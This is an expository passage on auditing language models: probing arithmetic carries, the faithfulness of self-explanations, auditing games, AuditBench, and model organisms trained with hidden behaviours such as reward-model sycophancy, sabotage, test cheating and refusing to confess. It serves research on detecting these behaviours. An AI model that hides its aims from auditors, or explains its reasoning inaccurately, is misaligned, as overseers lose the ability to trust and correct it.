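Being able to read a carry from a model's activations does not establish that the model uses it in the way schoolbook addition does. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested this on Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, whose developers have released versions from successive stages of training. Probes recovered the carries about equally well from an early version, trained on example answers, and from the final version, which had also been trained by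 reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Dalton then tried to change the carries, using 64 pairs of problems in which a different carry should alter just one digit. Intervening through a learned mapping, of the kind used in tests of causal abstraction, produced the predicted answer in 1.6 percent of cases in the early version and 12.5 percent in the final one. Copying activations directly never produced it.

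When a search doesn't find an expected variable, the reason can be unclear, as in the benchmark that looked for the carry in two-digit sums. The tools may have failed, or the model may add without a carry. Dalton also suggests that the model may spread the carry over many places, or that the interventions may have been made at the wrong point.

### When the model explains itself

The final Olmo model made better use of written steps. All three versions that Dalton compared answered more accurately when they continued from reasoning the final version had written. In that version, blocking attention to statements about carries changed later predictions more than blocking attention to randomly chosen statements. Reasoning written before an answer can therefore influence it, and an auditor can check each written step against a known algorithm.

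An explanation that a model writes after answering may not describe how it reached the answer. When the Anthropic researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, but the tracing had found no such procedure. An auditor who compared this explanation with schoolbook addition would have found that both the answer and the method matched. Claude had learned to explain sums from text in which people explain them, while its way of doing sums had developed separately.

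*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a self-explanation comes from a further computation, which starts from the finished answer and need not involve whatever produced it. Collecting more explanations does not help. When an explanation omits something that influenced the answer, the explaining computation may have ignored that influence or used it without mentioning it.

A model's descriptions of itself can become more accurate with training. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports that a model's decisions correlated at 0.82 with the decisions it was supposed to learn, but its descriptions of itself correlated at only 0.25 with its actual decisions. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe itself. The paper treats whether the descriptions and the behaviour share a mechanism as a separate question.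 *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) investigates whether models can also learn to describe their internal mechanisms, and whether a model can describe its own better than other models can.

### Hiding a behaviour for auditors to find

Most concerns about general models involve behaviour such as deception or flattery, for which no answer table exists. In an *auditing game*, one team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and other teams try to discover it. The first team knows what the behaviour is, so it can score the other teams' answers.

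The model in Anthropic's 2025 game had learned to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a model's answers during training, and to hide this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered this aim.

People can play the same game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built AI agents that can start afresh as often as necessary. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent won the 2025 game only 13 percent of the time. The agents tended to fixate on an early guess, and combining the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42 percent. These figures may be too high, because the researchers also used the game while developing the agents.

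Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report a better result on an easier problem. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. But the saboteurs were not trained to conceal themselves, and five models are a small sample.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test. They gave copies of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. Some copies learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from invented documents describing it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each copy not to confess, which makes 56 models. An AI agent questioned each model and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. These are some of the overall results:

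| Help given to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| A second model writes texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A second model prompts the target to write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| A second model supplies openings for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of earlier automated tests | 30.9% |
| Changing the target's activations to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

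The three best tools do not use the model's internals. By contrast, Anthropic had found interpretability tools important for winning the 2025 game. The target model's training may explain some of the difference. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, tools that read or change activations raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by three to four percentage points.

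### The model organism lottery

AuditBench did not make every version of a behaviour equally strong, and a behaviour that appears more often is easier to notice. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this. It studied *model organisms*, which are models that researchers have deliberately trained to have an unwanted or unusual behaviour. These models stated false facts about baking cakes, favoured Italian food, or brought up submarines in conversations about the military. The researchers trained each behaviour in seven ways and adjusted the training until nearly all versions showed it about equally often when the topic came up.

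The versions still differed greatly in how easily tools could detect the behaviour. One tool was an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The researchers ran it on texts unrelated to the hidden behaviour. They also trained "student" models to imitate the outputs of models that already had the behaviour. These were its average success rates:

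| How the model acquired the behaviour | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All models with direct training, on average | 41.1% |
| Direct training, with the behaviour built into the original preference data | 10.8% |
| Imitating a model trained on example conversations | 28.9% |
| Imitating a model trained on invented documents | 21.7% |
| Imitating a model given extra preference training | 6.0% |

Preference training shows a model pairs of answers and rewards the better one. The version in the second row is closest to how an unwanted behaviour might arise by accident, because the examples were part of the model's ordinary training. The researchers suspect that the usual method, extra training on a narrow set of texts, leaves traces of those texts' unnatural style, so a tool may succeed by detecting the traces. A student model learns only from another model's ordinary answers and may not inherit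 these traces.

These results don't suggest a simple correction. The ranking of training methods changed between behaviours and sometimes between base models. Mixing in unrelated text, which one might expect to hide the behaviour, made the oracle less accurate in two comparisons, made it more accurate in two and made little difference in four. Changing the order of the training data had little effect for the one behaviour where this was tested, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain the differences.

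A claim that a tool detects hidden behaviour is incomplete unless it states how the tested models were trained. Testing a tool on fifty models trained by one method can measure precisely how well it works on models trained that way, but the test still samples only one training method. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing tools on models trained by many methods and reporting how strongly each model shows its hidden behaviour.

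Their strongest results also came from comparing a model with the version from before the behaviour was added. Auditors usually have no such version for a behaviour that developed in ordinary training. The experiments used harmless behaviours and models with about a billion parameters, so the exact rates may not apply to larger systems. AuditBench found a similar dependence on training in a model with 70 billion parameters, but it did not match the behaviours for strength.

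### Rules that cover only part of the task

A full reference system determines the output for each input, while a partial specification only rules out some outputs. Checking whether angular momentum was conserved, for example, revealed a fault in one of the orbit networks that its position errors had not. But a network can pass this check and still produce the orbit of a different planet.

Programmers face the same problem with unit tests. A test that checks only whether a sorting program's output is in ascending order also passes a program that returns an empty list. Also requiring the output to contain exactly the original items rules out that program, and the two requirements together determine the answer. The tests still run on only a few lists, so a program could pass by storing the answers to those. Writing programs that do this is one of the behaviours Sheshadri and colleagues trained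 into their models.

A specification can also exclude correct outputs. The collision-avoidance networks broke a rule about when "no action" may come last, and the researchers decided that the rule was too strict. Even a law of physics can be wrong. General relativity explains about 43 arcseconds per century of the slow turning of Mercury's orbit that Newton's law does not. If a network learned this extra turning from precise observations, its outputs would violate Newton's law but be correct.

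The wording of a legal rule often leaves cases undecided. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term *open texture* for the fact that a definition cannot settle every future case. H. L. A. Hart applied the term to law, using the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles or roller skates. Lon Fuller replied with the example of a working army truck that some citizens want to put on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but a rule meant to keep the park quiet and safe may have no reason to exclude it.

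Suppose a network decides what may enter the park and agrees with the written rule wherever the rule is clear. The rule is unclear about bicycles, so the network could admit or refuse them without affecting its score. It would also be marked correct for refusing the memorial, although the people who wrote the rule might have wanted to admit it. Agreeing with the rule is therefore weaker than agreeing with the people who wrote it, who may not have considered the case or may disagree about it.

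The tort experiments avoided this problem by settling the open questions before the case reached the network. One of the ten facts was whether common opinion makes a person answerable for the cause of an act. A court would have to argue about that, but the network received it as a yes or no. The welfare benefit has similar gaps. The rule requires the claimant to be married to the patient, and the network's perfect agreement with it would not show whether a partner of thirty years should qualify.

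Past decisions can show how courts fill such gaps, and a network might learn this from them. But then we can't use the written rule to check what the network has learned beyond it. When the network and the rule conflict, a person has to decide which one is wrong.

### Do lessons from small systems transfer?

The argument for small systems is strongest for faults in learning. The welfare networks ignored two conditions because so few training cases depended on them, and this cause is not peculiar to small networks. A general model can learn from similarly uneven data, but an auditor who doesn't know the rule would see only the high score. Small systems also make it easier to notice when a tool fails. If a tool cannot find a known mechanism, the test provides no evidence that it can find an unknown one, even if some peculiarity of the test caused the failure.

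Success is harder to carry over. Many of the methods that work on modular addition require running the network on every pair of numbers, and no such list exists for a language model's inputs. Artificial test networks may also make the wrong tools look good, since compiled transformers, for example, consist mostly of zeros. AuditBench gives direct evidence that an easier test can mislead. It refined its tools by checking whether their output contained clues to a hidden behaviour, but some tools that supplied good clues did not help the agent using them. In one case, a sparse autoencoder found features related to programming competitions in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the agent still asked generic questions about puzzles.

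The work on addition gives evidence for both sides. Nikankin and colleagues doubted that findings from small networks would extend to general models, and Llama did not add months modulo 12. But it did use waves, which researchers might not have looked for without the small networks. The hypothesis from those networks was partly right, and researchers had to experiment on Llama itself to find out which part. They could run those experiments because 6 + 8 has a known answer. To test a hypothesis about why a model flatters its users, they would first have to decide what output the intervention should produce.

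The language models in these studies of addition are also small compared with the most capable ones. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* notes that frontier models can do two or three steps of arithmetic before writing anything, and argues that they must represent intermediate results such as the 7 in (3 + 4) × 2. Researchers can use a known calculation to decide which intermediate results to look for, but a larger model may reach the answer without some of them.
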